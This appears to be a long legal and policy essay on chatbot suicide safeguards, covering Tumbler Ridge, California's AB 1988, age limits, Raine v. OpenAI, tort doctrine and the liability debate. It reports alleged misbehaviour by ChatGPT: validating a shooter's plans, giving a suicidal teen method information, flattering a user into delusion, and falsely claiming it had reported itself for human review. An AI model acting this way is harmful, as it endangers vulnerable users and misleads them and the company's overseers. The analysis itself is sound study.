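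Limiting access to means, which makes it harder for someone to act on a suicidal impulse, can work without identifying anyone as at risk. Lubin and colleagues (2010), in *Decrease in Suicide Rates After a Change of Policy Reducing Access to Firearms in Adolescents*, studied the Israeli army after it stopped letting soldiers take their weapons home at weekends. The suicide rate fell by 40%, with most of the drop at weekends. The study only compared rates before and after the change, but the weekend timing makes coincidence less likely. A chatbot can encourage someone to ask a relative to lock away anything they might use to harm themselves, a step safety plans often include.

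A chatbot company should not use these percentages to forecast its own results. The patients had all come to an emergency department, and hospital staff had met them and had their names and phone numbers. A chatbot user who fills in a safety plan alone gets neither a person's help in writing it nor the follow-up calls, and nobody knows how much of the benefit came from the calls.

The benefit also shrinks when fewer people are at risk. If 0.5% of flagged users would otherwise show suicidal behavior within six months, the same proportional reduction would mean one fewer case for about every 470 people treated, instead of every 44. The plan might still be well worth offering if it costs almost nothing, but a program of phone calls would be expensive.

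### Tumbler Ridge

The question of whether to involve the police changes when a user may hurt somebody else. Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded others in a mass shooting at a secondary school in British Columbia on February 10, 2026. According to a legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not told the Canadian police. The shooter opened another account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack. Court filings described in the analysis allege that ChatGPT validated the shooter's violent ideas and helped plan the attack.

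The ban left a clear record that OpenAI had noticed a danger and responded, but it failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. Banning an account also does nothing about the person's intentions, and it may make the person harder to track if the company doesn't recognize their new account.

Whether OpenAI should have called the police seems easier to judge now because we know what the shooter did later. To decide whether its choice was reasonable given the information it had at the time, you would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming and what their owners went on to do. Failing to report them would be hard to defend if there were ten, but reporting 50,000 would have overwhelmed the police with false alarms. It is also unclear what the police would have done with a report.

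OpenAI has since become more open about its dealings with the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarizes an October 30 post in which the company reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about 15 a week from a product with more than 900 million weekly users, which suggests a very high threshold for referral. Like a count of banners, this total measures only how often the company acted. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals concerned a real threat or led to any action.

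The same post announced tighter limits on what ChatGPT will tell anyone about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. When recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI is working on ways to intervene earlier and plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which the user fixates on violence. These limits don't require anyone to predict who will attack, so a false alarm, which might deny a history student a detailed answer, does much less harm than a police visit.

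British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The suit also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised after the attack (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

OpenAI still holds much of the evidence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company would not give the government the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the detector, the reviewers or the threshold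 was at fault until they see how the reviewers reached their decision.

### California's pause bill

A company can also stop the conversation without calling anyone. As of February 2026, Google's published policy for Gemini was to redirect users to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation when it flagged a high probability of suicide or self-harm. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin wanted to require something similar of every companion chatbot in California, a category that can include general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

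Pellerin's bill, AB 1988, originally called for a 20-minute pause in the conversation. An April 2026 amendment, shown in the marked-up text in the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026), replaced this with a pause of no fixed length. When a user first expressed an intent or desire to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have to encourage them to seek human support, give the 988 details, and warn them that a second such statement within 72 hours would suspend the conversation. After the second statement, the chatbot would send only a crisis message until a human moderator had read the statements in context and decided what to do.

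Requiring two flagged statements before a pause cuts false alarms less when the classifier repeats its mistakes about the same person. If its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag only 0.01% of users twice, or 100 people in a million. It would flag 90% of those at risk twice, or 1,354 people, assuming they all said something alarming a second time. About 93% of pauses would then be justified. But someone writing a novel about a suicidal character will probably trigger the classifier every evening, and if all the errors were like that, only 12% of pauses would be justified, the same as when one statement is enough. The true share is somewhere in between, and a company could find it from its own logs.

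Supporters argued that suicidal crises are often brief, and that an interruption can stop spiraling thoughts and direct the user to trained people. Pellerin said that "every minute matters," and the sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, said that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes.

This is a reasonable argument for a short break followed by a conversation with a counselor. It fits the amended bill less well, because the bill set no deadline for the review. A user paused at three in the morning might wait hours for a moderator, and in the meantime could call a number they had already declined to call. The bill also didn't require the moderator to contact the user, and it let the company decide under its own policy whether to lift the pause, cancel the account or notify somebody. A company could have read the messages, closed the account and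 told no one, as OpenAI did before Tumbler Ridge.

The warning might also have led people to hide their distress. Someone who values the chatbot has a good reason not to mention their distress again after learning that doing so will make it stop responding. The number of second statements would then fall, and the company could mistake this for success.

The opponents made neither of these points. The California Broadband & Video Association objected that the bill defined companion chatbots too broadly, and asked for New York's narrower definition. No member voted against the bill in three Assembly committees, according to the California Assembly's floor analysis, *AB 1988* (2026). The objection about silencing users comes from Saltz and Leibowicz, who argue that ending a conversation and showing a crisis number isn't necessarily adequate support by clinical standards.

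The bill would also have required companies to keep a record of every crisis statement they detected, the length and conditions of every pause, and any action they took (GovBuddy, *AB 1988*, 2026). From 2028, they would have reported all of this each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, without identifying users. The pause lengths would have been useful for showing how long people in crisis had waited, but the reports would not have covered whether anyone contacted a counselor during a pause or came to harm after it.

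AB 1988 passed the Assembly in May, but Pellerin had all three of its scheduled Senate committee hearings canceled, the last on June 26. The legislative session has since ended, so the bill appears to have died without a Senate vote. Testing a pause would be better than mandating one. A company could give some users a five-minute break, leave other users' conversations uninterrupted, and see which group reaches a counselor more often.

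### Age limits

Many of these safeguards depend on knowing who is a child. Until recently, most companies asked users for their age and believed the answer. Adam's Law requires companies either to determine every user's age or to apply the main protections for children to everyone. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) explains that an app will mostly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system that places the user in one of four age brackets. On the web, where there may be no signal, California's proposed rules would accept methods such as a government ID or an age estimate from a facial scan, but not a user's own statement of their age.

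Age checks reduce adults' privacy too, because a company can't identify the children without checking everyone. A person who wants to ask an anonymous question about suicidal thoughts may be unwilling to show a passport first. A wrong age estimate can also lock an adult out or give a 15-year-old the adult version.

Companies that identify children can restrict what they discuss or how long they stay. Meta said in 2025 that it was blocking its chatbots from talking with teenagers about self-harm and suicide, according to AM 920 The Answer's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. Adam's Law sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. These limits are much stronger than TikTok's prompt, which teenagers could ignore, so they should at least reduce the time children spend on each product. They may not improve children's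 sleep or mood, and children can switch to another company's chatbot when the time runs out. The provision also makes no exception for a child who reaches the limit while talking about suicide.

A company can avoid most of the law's duties by excluding children. That would protect them from a dangerous product, but it could also send them from a fairly careful chatbot to a worse one, and the tests of companion apps suggest how much worse. To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow the teenagers who lose access, since the company will see only that they have gone.

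## Reading a safeguard record as a court does

When a family sues a chatbot company over a death, lawyers for the two sides go through the same conversations and count different things. The best-known example is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

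### One set of chats, two counts

In November 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times," as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. They added that, by his own account, he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. He had told the chatbot that he kept reaching out to people who ignored him.

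The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's classifier flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet no safeguard ever ended a conversation, notified his parents or made sure that he reached a person who could help.

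Both counts could be right, but they measure outputs, not what the referrals did for Adam or what acting on a flag would have done. To judge the referrals, a juror would need to read what ChatGPT wrote after them. The Raines call the referrals perfunctory and allege that ChatGPT often went on to give Adam the information he wanted.

OpenAI's account of Adam's isolation helps the company less than it might seem to. If Adam had told ChatGPT that people ignored his cries for help, advising him to reach out again was unlikely to work unless the chatbot also asked what had gone wrong. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots almost never ask that question.

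The flags need the same scrutiny. According to the complaint, the last photograph Adam uploaded showed his preparations and scored 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI could use that score to argue that its systems did not detect the danger that night, and the Raines could use it to argue that the detector was defective. The counts also depend heavily on definitions. The plaintiffs' *News Alert* (2025) reports self-harm language in 17% of about 300 chats a day in April, or roughly 50 a day, while the complaint cites "over 20" flagged messages a week. Either the classifier missed most of those chats or the two figures measure different things.

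When the classifier produced its scores also matters. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems scored every message as Adam sent it. But OpenAI also offers a moderation classifier to developers, so anyone with a transcript can score it later. A score in OpenAI's own logs from March 2025 would be evidence of what the company's systems registered while Adam was alive, whereas a score computed after his death would show only that the tool could have detected the danger.

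Outsiders may eventually be able to check some of this. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, but the family has since chosen to keep only part of them sealed, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025).

### The rules before his death

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It said it had learned this "over time" but gave no date, so the family's lawyers will want dated internal tests. They already cite two published scores for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It scored 100% on withholding self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts, and 73.5% in a later test with longer conversations. The later test may also have used harder prompts, but a company with only the first score had little reason to be confident that its safeguards would protect a user who sent hundreds of messages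 a day.

The amended complaint adds the more serious accusation that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules to keep people talking. It quotes three versions of the guidelines for ChatGPT's behavior.

| In force from | What the guidelines told ChatGPT to do |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, point them to support, and "not change or quit the conversation" |
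| February 2025 | Stay in the conversation, take extra care in risky situations, and not encourage or enable self-harm |

The Raines read the first version as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the quoted text is narrower. A boy who says he wants to die is not requesting content that promotes suicide, and there are good clinical reasons not to abandon him, as Saltz and Leibowicz argue.

If the quoted chats are accurate, some of ChatGPT's answers seem to have broken even the loosest version of the rule, which told it not to enable self-harm. The problem would then be more a failure to make the model follow its rules than a bad rule. The family can reply that the instruction to stay in the conversation gave the model many more chances to fail.

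No jury has weighed any of this. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge combined the Raines' suit with 11 others for joint handling and paused them all until a new judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There appears to be no trial date yet.

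### What a plaintiff has to prove

A civil suit starts with allegations. The company can ask the judge to dismiss it, and at that stage the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. If the judge lets the suit continue, each side can demand the other's documents, including logs and internal tests. At trial, the plaintiff usually has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not.

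The Raines make several claims at once, and a safeguard record plays a different role in each.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Referral log | Disclaimer | Classifier flag with no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and was careless | Evidence of some care | Evidence of some care | Evidence that the company could foresee the harm |
| Failure to warn | The company didn't warn of a danger it knew or could have known about | Little use, since a hotline number describes no danger in the product | A defense if it named the danger that came about | Evidence that the company knew of the danger |
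| Design defect | The product was less safe than users expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | Evidence of a safety feature | A weak defense if a safer design was reasonable | Evidence that a safer design was feasible |
| Causation (part of all three) | The fault was a substantial factor in the harm | Support for the argument that help was on offer and made no difference | Similar support, if the user saw it | Evidence of a chance to act, but not that acting would have worked |

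### When a flag calls for a response

Judge Learned Hand gave a famous account of carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. In a slightly modernized form, it is careless to skip a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance that it would prevent the loss, and L is the size of the loss. California jurors don't get a formula. They decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, but the formula shows why flags matter.

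Suppose a ten-minute review costs $10 and a court values a life at $10 million. If reviewing a user with one faint flag has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a death, the expected benefit is $1, and skipping the review is reasonable. If the user has dozens of strong flags and the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is $1,000. The numbers are invented, but they show how a company can reasonably ignore most single flags because of false alarms and still be careless in ignoring 377 from one teenager.

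A referral log is evidence of care, but it may be weak evidence when nearly every chatbot shows referrals. Following industry custom helps a defendant but doesn't prove that the defendant took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried them. Hand wrote that a whole industry can be careless, and this could be true of chatbot companies if they only show users a phone number.

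OpenAI's better argument may be that it had no duty to act. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counseled him. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who aren't therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to professional care. If a judge treats ChatGPT like those pastors, negligence law may not have required even one referral.

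The Raines can answer that ChatGPT added to the danger their son was in, rather than only failing to rescue him. They allege that it gave him information and encouragement, and someone who adds to a danger owes more care than a bystander.

The question of duty also comes up when a user harms other people. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A strong flag in the gunman's account would undercut the claim about knowledge, but it wouldn't settle whether OpenAI had to warn anyone.

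### Why a warning may not be enough

Under California law, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew about or could have known about from the science of the time. A hotline number gives users a place to get help with a crisis, but it doesn't warn them that the chatbot might make the crisis worse. The Raines say OpenAI should have warned that users can become dependent on ChatGPT and that its safeguards have limits. They argue that such warnings would have led them to prevent or monitor Adam's use. The count of hotline messages is OpenAI's best figure, but the Raines allege that those messages created a false impression of safety.

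A disclaimer works better as a defense when it warns of what went wrong. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who says that inaccurate medical advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes at least covers that danger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. She never saw the chat, so the notice was useless to her, and only a change to the product could have protected her.

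A design-defect claim requires a product, so a judge must first decide whether a chatbot is one. The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with its characters. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go forward. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

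*Garcia* gives plaintiffs a reason to frame a complaint around features (age checks, detectors, the lack of an automatic stop) more than around particular sentences the chatbot wrote. But a Florida trial judge's ruling can't bind a court in California, and the judge was assuming that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

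Plaintiffs in California can prove a design defect in two ways, and the Raines plead both. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, for example because its safeguards weakened during normal use. Or they can show that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The California Supreme Court put that burden on manufacturers in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A company with no evidence that its safeguards work could struggle to meet it.

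OpenAI's warnings might not be enough to answer a design claim. The usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't binding, but courts often follow it. Under the *Restatement*, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should do so and not merely warn about it, because users may miss a warning, let their attention slip or have too little reason to obey it. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

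In the Massachusetts case *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), a worker caught his foot in a garbage truck's compacting machinery, a danger he already understood. The court held that a manufacturer can't escape liability just by warning of a serious injury that a slight change in design would prevent.

If warnings rarely change what people do, as the experiments on chatbot warnings suggest, OpenAI can argue that one more would not have saved Adam, which weakens the Raines' failure-to-warn claim. But the same evidence strengthens their design claim, because a company can't count on a warning to make up for a dangerous design.

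The Raines still need a convincing safer design. They propose that ChatGPT end conversations about suicide, and they point out that it already refuses requests for copyrighted text. This shows that OpenAI can make a model refuse certain requests reliably, but not that ending conversations about suicide is safer. In one refusal they quote, ChatGPT turned down an image request but continued the conversation by offering to help with something else.

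In an open letter, clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thoughts by stating that it isn't human and giving the 988 crisis line number. A court that accepted this as the safer design would reward a disclaimer and a referral, whose benefits are largely unproven. A design that refused to discuss suicide methods but kept talking to the user would be easier to defend on the evidence.

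### Would it have made a difference?

Causation is probably OpenAI's strongest defense. Courts have traditionally hesitated to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is liable only if the carelessness left the person unable to resist the impulse to suicide. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress is liable if the conduct was a substantial factor in the death. This may be partly why the plaintiffs stress that their amended complaint moves the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. But a company can decide to loosen a rule without intending to cause anyone serious distress.

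A death can have several causes, so a jury could find that Adam was already at high risk and that ChatGPT was still a substantial factor in his death. But his earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to say what would have happened without the chatbot, or with a better one.

Statistics create a further problem for plaintiffs. Suppose a company leaves out a safeguard that would prevent a share f of deaths and make nobody worse off. Without other evidence, the chance that it would have saved any particular person who died is also f. A plaintiff who must show that it more likely than not would have done so needs

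f > 50%

In the study of American veterans' hospitals, suicidal behavior was about 43% less common among patients who got safety plans and follow-up calls, and few suicide-prevention measures work that well.

Suppose a chatbot company left out an equally effective safeguard and 100 of its users died. The safeguard would have saved about 43 of them, but the company could win all 100 cases if the plaintiffs had no evidence except the 43% figure.

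In practice, plaintiffs have more evidence than a percentage. A transcript may show that someone hesitated, wanted to be found, or acted on a particular answer, and jurors can draw conclusions from it. Courts also sometimes make the defendant prove that its failure did not cause the harm. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. Nobody saw them drown. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the motel, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A family might try the same argument against a company that ignored its own alarms, though the comparison is imperfect because a chatbot leaves a transcript.

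Governments can often avoid the problem because state consumer-protection laws generally let an attorney general challenge misleading safety claims without proving that they caused a particular death. If a company had told parents that its product was safe, a count of referrals would be a poor answer to such a challenge. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and that many of their accusations resemble those in earlier suits against Meta.

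### Improvements after a death

To avoid discouraging repairs, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using safety measures added after an injury to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. If a company added parental alerts a month after a teenager died, for example, a jury might otherwise take this as an admission that the product should have had them all along. Plaintiffs can still use the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that the alerts were feasible if the company disputes it.

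California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code bars using later improvements to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the California Supreme Court held that the section doesn't apply to strict liability, where a plaintiff can win without proving negligence. The plaintiff blamed an accident on an aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer later switched to iron. The court doubted that a mass producer would keep selling a dangerous product, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

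The Raines bring both negligence and strict-liability claims, so a judge might let jurors consider OpenAI's later parental controls for one but tell them to ignore them for the other, an instruction that would be hard to follow. The rules could also lead to different results in related cases. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) describes a federal suit by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. In April 2026 a judge let it continue alongside a state suit by the mother's estate. Evidence of the same improvement might help prove a design defect in state court but not in federal court.

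These rules don't protect anything OpenAI did before Adam died, so the family can use the guideline changes of 2024 and 2025 and any earlier tests showing that safeguards weakened. The rules mainly cover repairs, so many courts admit a company's later analysis of what went wrong. It is uncertain whether a court would admit OpenAI's August 2025 post, because it mixes an admission about long conversations with plans to fix the problem.

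### When a record proves that the company knew

Allan Brooks's suit shows how plaintiffs can use safety flags when nobody was suicidal. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that in May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a business owner in Ontario, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery that threatened the world's encryption. He spent more than 300 hours on the product in three weeks and asked it over 50 times for a reality check. Each time, he says, it assured him that the discovery was real.

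Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's safety classifiers on one of the conversations. Of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages, the classifiers flagged 83% for excessive validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling Brooks that he was unique. Unlike the flags in the Raine case, these are on the chatbot's messages, not the user's, so OpenAI couldn't dismiss them by saying that users joke or write fiction.

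But Adler produced the scores afterwards. They are good evidence that OpenAI had a tool that could have detected the problem, and weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about Brooks at the time. His lawyers leave both possibilities open, alleging that OpenAI's safeguards either failed or were never switched on for such conversations. The complaint also gives no rate for ordinary chats. If the classifiers flag half of all replies for excessive validation, the design looks worse, but Brooks's conversation stands out less as an emergency. (Parts of the complaint seem to come from another plaintiff's suit, since it asks for judgment for "Allan Madden" and mentions "her" lost apartment.)

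When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. It told him that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI's safety teams and marked it for human review. According to the complaint, it could do neither. The transcript therefore describes a safeguard that never ran, so anyone checking whether a company responded to a danger needs its internal logs as well as the chat.

Brooks also emailed OpenAI, and a support agent eventually replied that his case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards." That reply can't prove what OpenAI knew while he was deluded, but it could help a later user with a similar injury show that the company had already heard of the problem. Every complaint, lawsuit and bad test result can have this effect. Knowledge may also raise the damages. California allows punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, when clear and convincing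 evidence shows that a company consciously disregarded people's safety.

A company can't solve this by keeping no records. Negligence covers what it should have known as well as what it knew, and courts can penalize it for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit. A company is safer with a record of how it handled each serious flag, including who read the conversation, how soon, and why they did or didn't act. If someone at OpenAI had read one of Adam's 23 highest-scoring messages and called his parents that day, OpenAI's lawyers would probably be citing the flag in its defense.

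## Weighing whether lawsuits improve safeguards

A lawsuit concerns what happened to one user, but the threat of more lawsuits can change what companies build for everyone. Legal scholars and plaintiffs' lawyers disagree about whether this pressure improves chatbots.

### The case for a liability shield

In April 2026, Jess Miers and Ray Yeh argued in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that lawsuits could leave people in distress worse off. Miers teaches law at the University of Akron, where Yeh is a student. They point out that more than a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, while nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help. In a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide.

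No company can prevent every suicide. Miers and Yeh argue that if courts may blame a company for any conversation later linked to a death, its safest course is to recite the 988 number at any sign of distress or end the conversation. Either response can shame people or discourage them from saying more. Developing better ways to help becomes legally risky, because some of the people they are meant to help will harm themselves anyway. Miers and Yeh say social media companies have already reacted to legal pressure by hiding or banning talk of suicide, which pushed it into places with less oversight.

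Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, took up their argument in *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*. He compares chatbots with early online message boards. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated a service as the publisher of a user's post because it moderated its boards, which made it legally safer to moderate nothing. Congress responded with Section 230, which protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, whether or not the services moderate. Masnick wants a "targeted liability shield" so that a company that tries to help a distressed user doesn't face more legal risk than one whose chatbot refuses to talk.

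In the comments on a second article, Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, Miers added that a family could sue a company for ending a conversation with someone in crisis. The claim would probably fail at trial, but if a judge let it go forward, the cost of fighting it might make a small company settle.

Miers and Yeh cite stronger evidence that some people value chatbots than that lawsuits would take the help away. The 30 Replika users are under 3% of those surveyed, and they were giving their own judgment of what would have happened without it. None of the figures compares companies that face more liability with companies that face less. Miers acknowledges that new laws do not seem to have stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models so far, though she expects this could change as lawsuits increase.

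The argument also mixes lawsuits with statutes. Masnick's main example of a rule that produces hotline messages is a California law that requires companies to have a crisis protocol. A shield against lawsuits would leave that requirement in place.

### The case for suing

Plaintiffs' lawyers doubt that companies would do enough if nobody could sue them. In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that companies may keep harmful features that hold users' attention because such features make money. Four of the eight authors work at Tech Justice Law, the organization behind Allan Brooks's suit and one of those behind Megan Garcia's, so this is largely the view of people who sue chatbot companies.

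After reviewing nearly 100 earlier remedies, from tobacco settlements to privacy cases, they concluded that even large verdicts are unlikely to make products much safer on their own, since a rich company can pay and carry on as before. They want courts and settlements to require changes to the product itself. For example, a settlement with the e-cigarette maker JUUL limited how much one customer could buy, to make it harder to resell to minors. Another required the game company Epic Games to turn off voice and text chat for children by default. These cases show that the law can force a redesign, but not that children were better off afterwards.

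Chapman and colleagues leave out staff training, a standard part of US government settlements with technology companies, because it has no record of structurally improving design. They reject remedies that depend mainly on users' consent because people stop paying attention to frequent prompts. Miers and Yeh might well agree with these exclusions, since both kinds of remedy are easy to document.

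In *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, psychiatrist Allen Frances and lawyer Grunschlag say they think successful lawsuits are the most powerful way to get protections built into chatbots. They expect little from bad publicity or campaigns for regulation. They rely on a comparison with tobacco and drug companies, which is suggestive but doesn't establish that chatbot companies will respond the same way.

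Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that companies would otherwise keep private. The public knows that TikTok's time-limit prompt cut teenagers' use of the app by only about ninety seconds a day largely because Kentucky sued. Even if the suit never leads to a better prompt, the evidence is useful because other companies and lawmakers can stop assuming that such prompts work.

### Paying for what a court can see

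*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a model of a worker with several tasks to explain why rewarding visible effort can backfire. Attention to one task takes attention from the rest, so a bonus for a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. A factory worker paid by the piece may turn out more pieces of lower quality. In the model, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even when one of the tasks is easy to measure.

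A chatbot company faces a similar choice if courts give it credit mainly for safeguards that leave a record. Suppose it has $10 million to spend on helping users in crisis. It puts r million into referrals, which its servers log, and u million into teaching the model to ask what keeps people from getting help, which no log counts. The number of people helped is

20√r + 60√u

The square roots mean that each extra million does less good than the one before. If the company cares only about users, it will spend $1 million on referrals and $9 million on the unlogged improvement, and help 200 people. But referrals may also protect it in court. If it gives that protection a weight of k, on the same scale as people helped, it will choose the split that maximizes

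(20 + k)√r + 60√u

| Weight on legal protection (k) | Spent on referrals | Spent on the improvement | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $9 million | 200 |
| 40 | $5 million | $5 million | 179 |
| 160 | $9 million | $1 million | 120 |

The company has the most impressive log in the last row, where it helps the fewest people.

This is a simplified version of the argument for a shield, and it assumes that the budget stays at $10 million. If the company would spend only $2 million without the threat of lawsuits, even a perfect split would help just 89 people, fewer than the badly divided $10 million. For the shield to help more people, the company would have to keep spending more than $3.6 million. Much of the disagreement between Miers and Yeh and the plaintiffs' lawyers is therefore about how much companies would spend on safety if nobody could sue them, which nobody outside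 the companies knows. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage works only if the worker will make some effort without a bonus.

Courts can also see more than this example suggests. Jurors can read a transcript, including what the chatbot said after it gave the hotline number, and the Raines' lawyers are the ones attacking OpenAI's count of referrals. But courts mostly see failures. A user who survives because the chatbot asked a good question has no reason to sue, so that success will probably never come up at trial.

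Uncertainty about the law can also distort what companies do. No jury has yet decided how much care a chatbot company owes a suicidal user. In a model that applies to any vague legal standard, Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that a company may respond with too little care or too much. It may do too little because it might never have to pay for the harm it causes. It may do too much because a little more care reduces its chance of having to pay at all. At the level of risk that is best for society, the balance between the two is

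(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

where L is the expected harm, F is the chance that a court holds the company liable, and L′ and F′ are the rates at which each rises as the company takes more risk. If the result is positive, the company has a reason to take too little care. If it is negative, the company has a reason to take too much.

The two theories fit together. Suppose a company's product causes $100 million in expected harm and there is a 20% chance that it will have to pay, so its expected bill is $20 million. It can buy either of two precautions for $1 million each:

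- A visible precaution prevents only $0.5 million of harm but impresses courts, cutting the chance of liability to 15%. The expected bill falls to 0.15 × $99.5 million, or about $14.9 million, so the company buys it.
- An invisible precaution prevents $3 million of harm but leaves the chance of liability at 20%. The expected bill falls by 0.20 × $3 million, or $0.6 million, so the company doesn't buy it.

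The company has wasted money on one precaution and skipped one that was worth three times its cost.

Calfee and Craswell found that the reason for excessive care disappears if a careless company pays only for the harm beyond what a careful company would have caused. But a jury that finds a company responsible for a death usually awards the family's whole loss, so chatbot companies may still take excessive care.

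Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, already advises chatbot companies to assess, harden and document their systems before lawsuits or regulators force them to. Hardening a system might protect users, but documenting it mainly protects the company unless somebody uses the documents to find and fix problems.

### When clinicians fear lawsuits

Medicine is a useful test of these theories because clinicians have faced the threat of lawsuits for much longer than chatbot companies have. The closest parallel to a logged referral is the no-suicide contract, in which a patient promises, aloud or in writing, to avoid self-harm or to seek help if the urge gets too strong.

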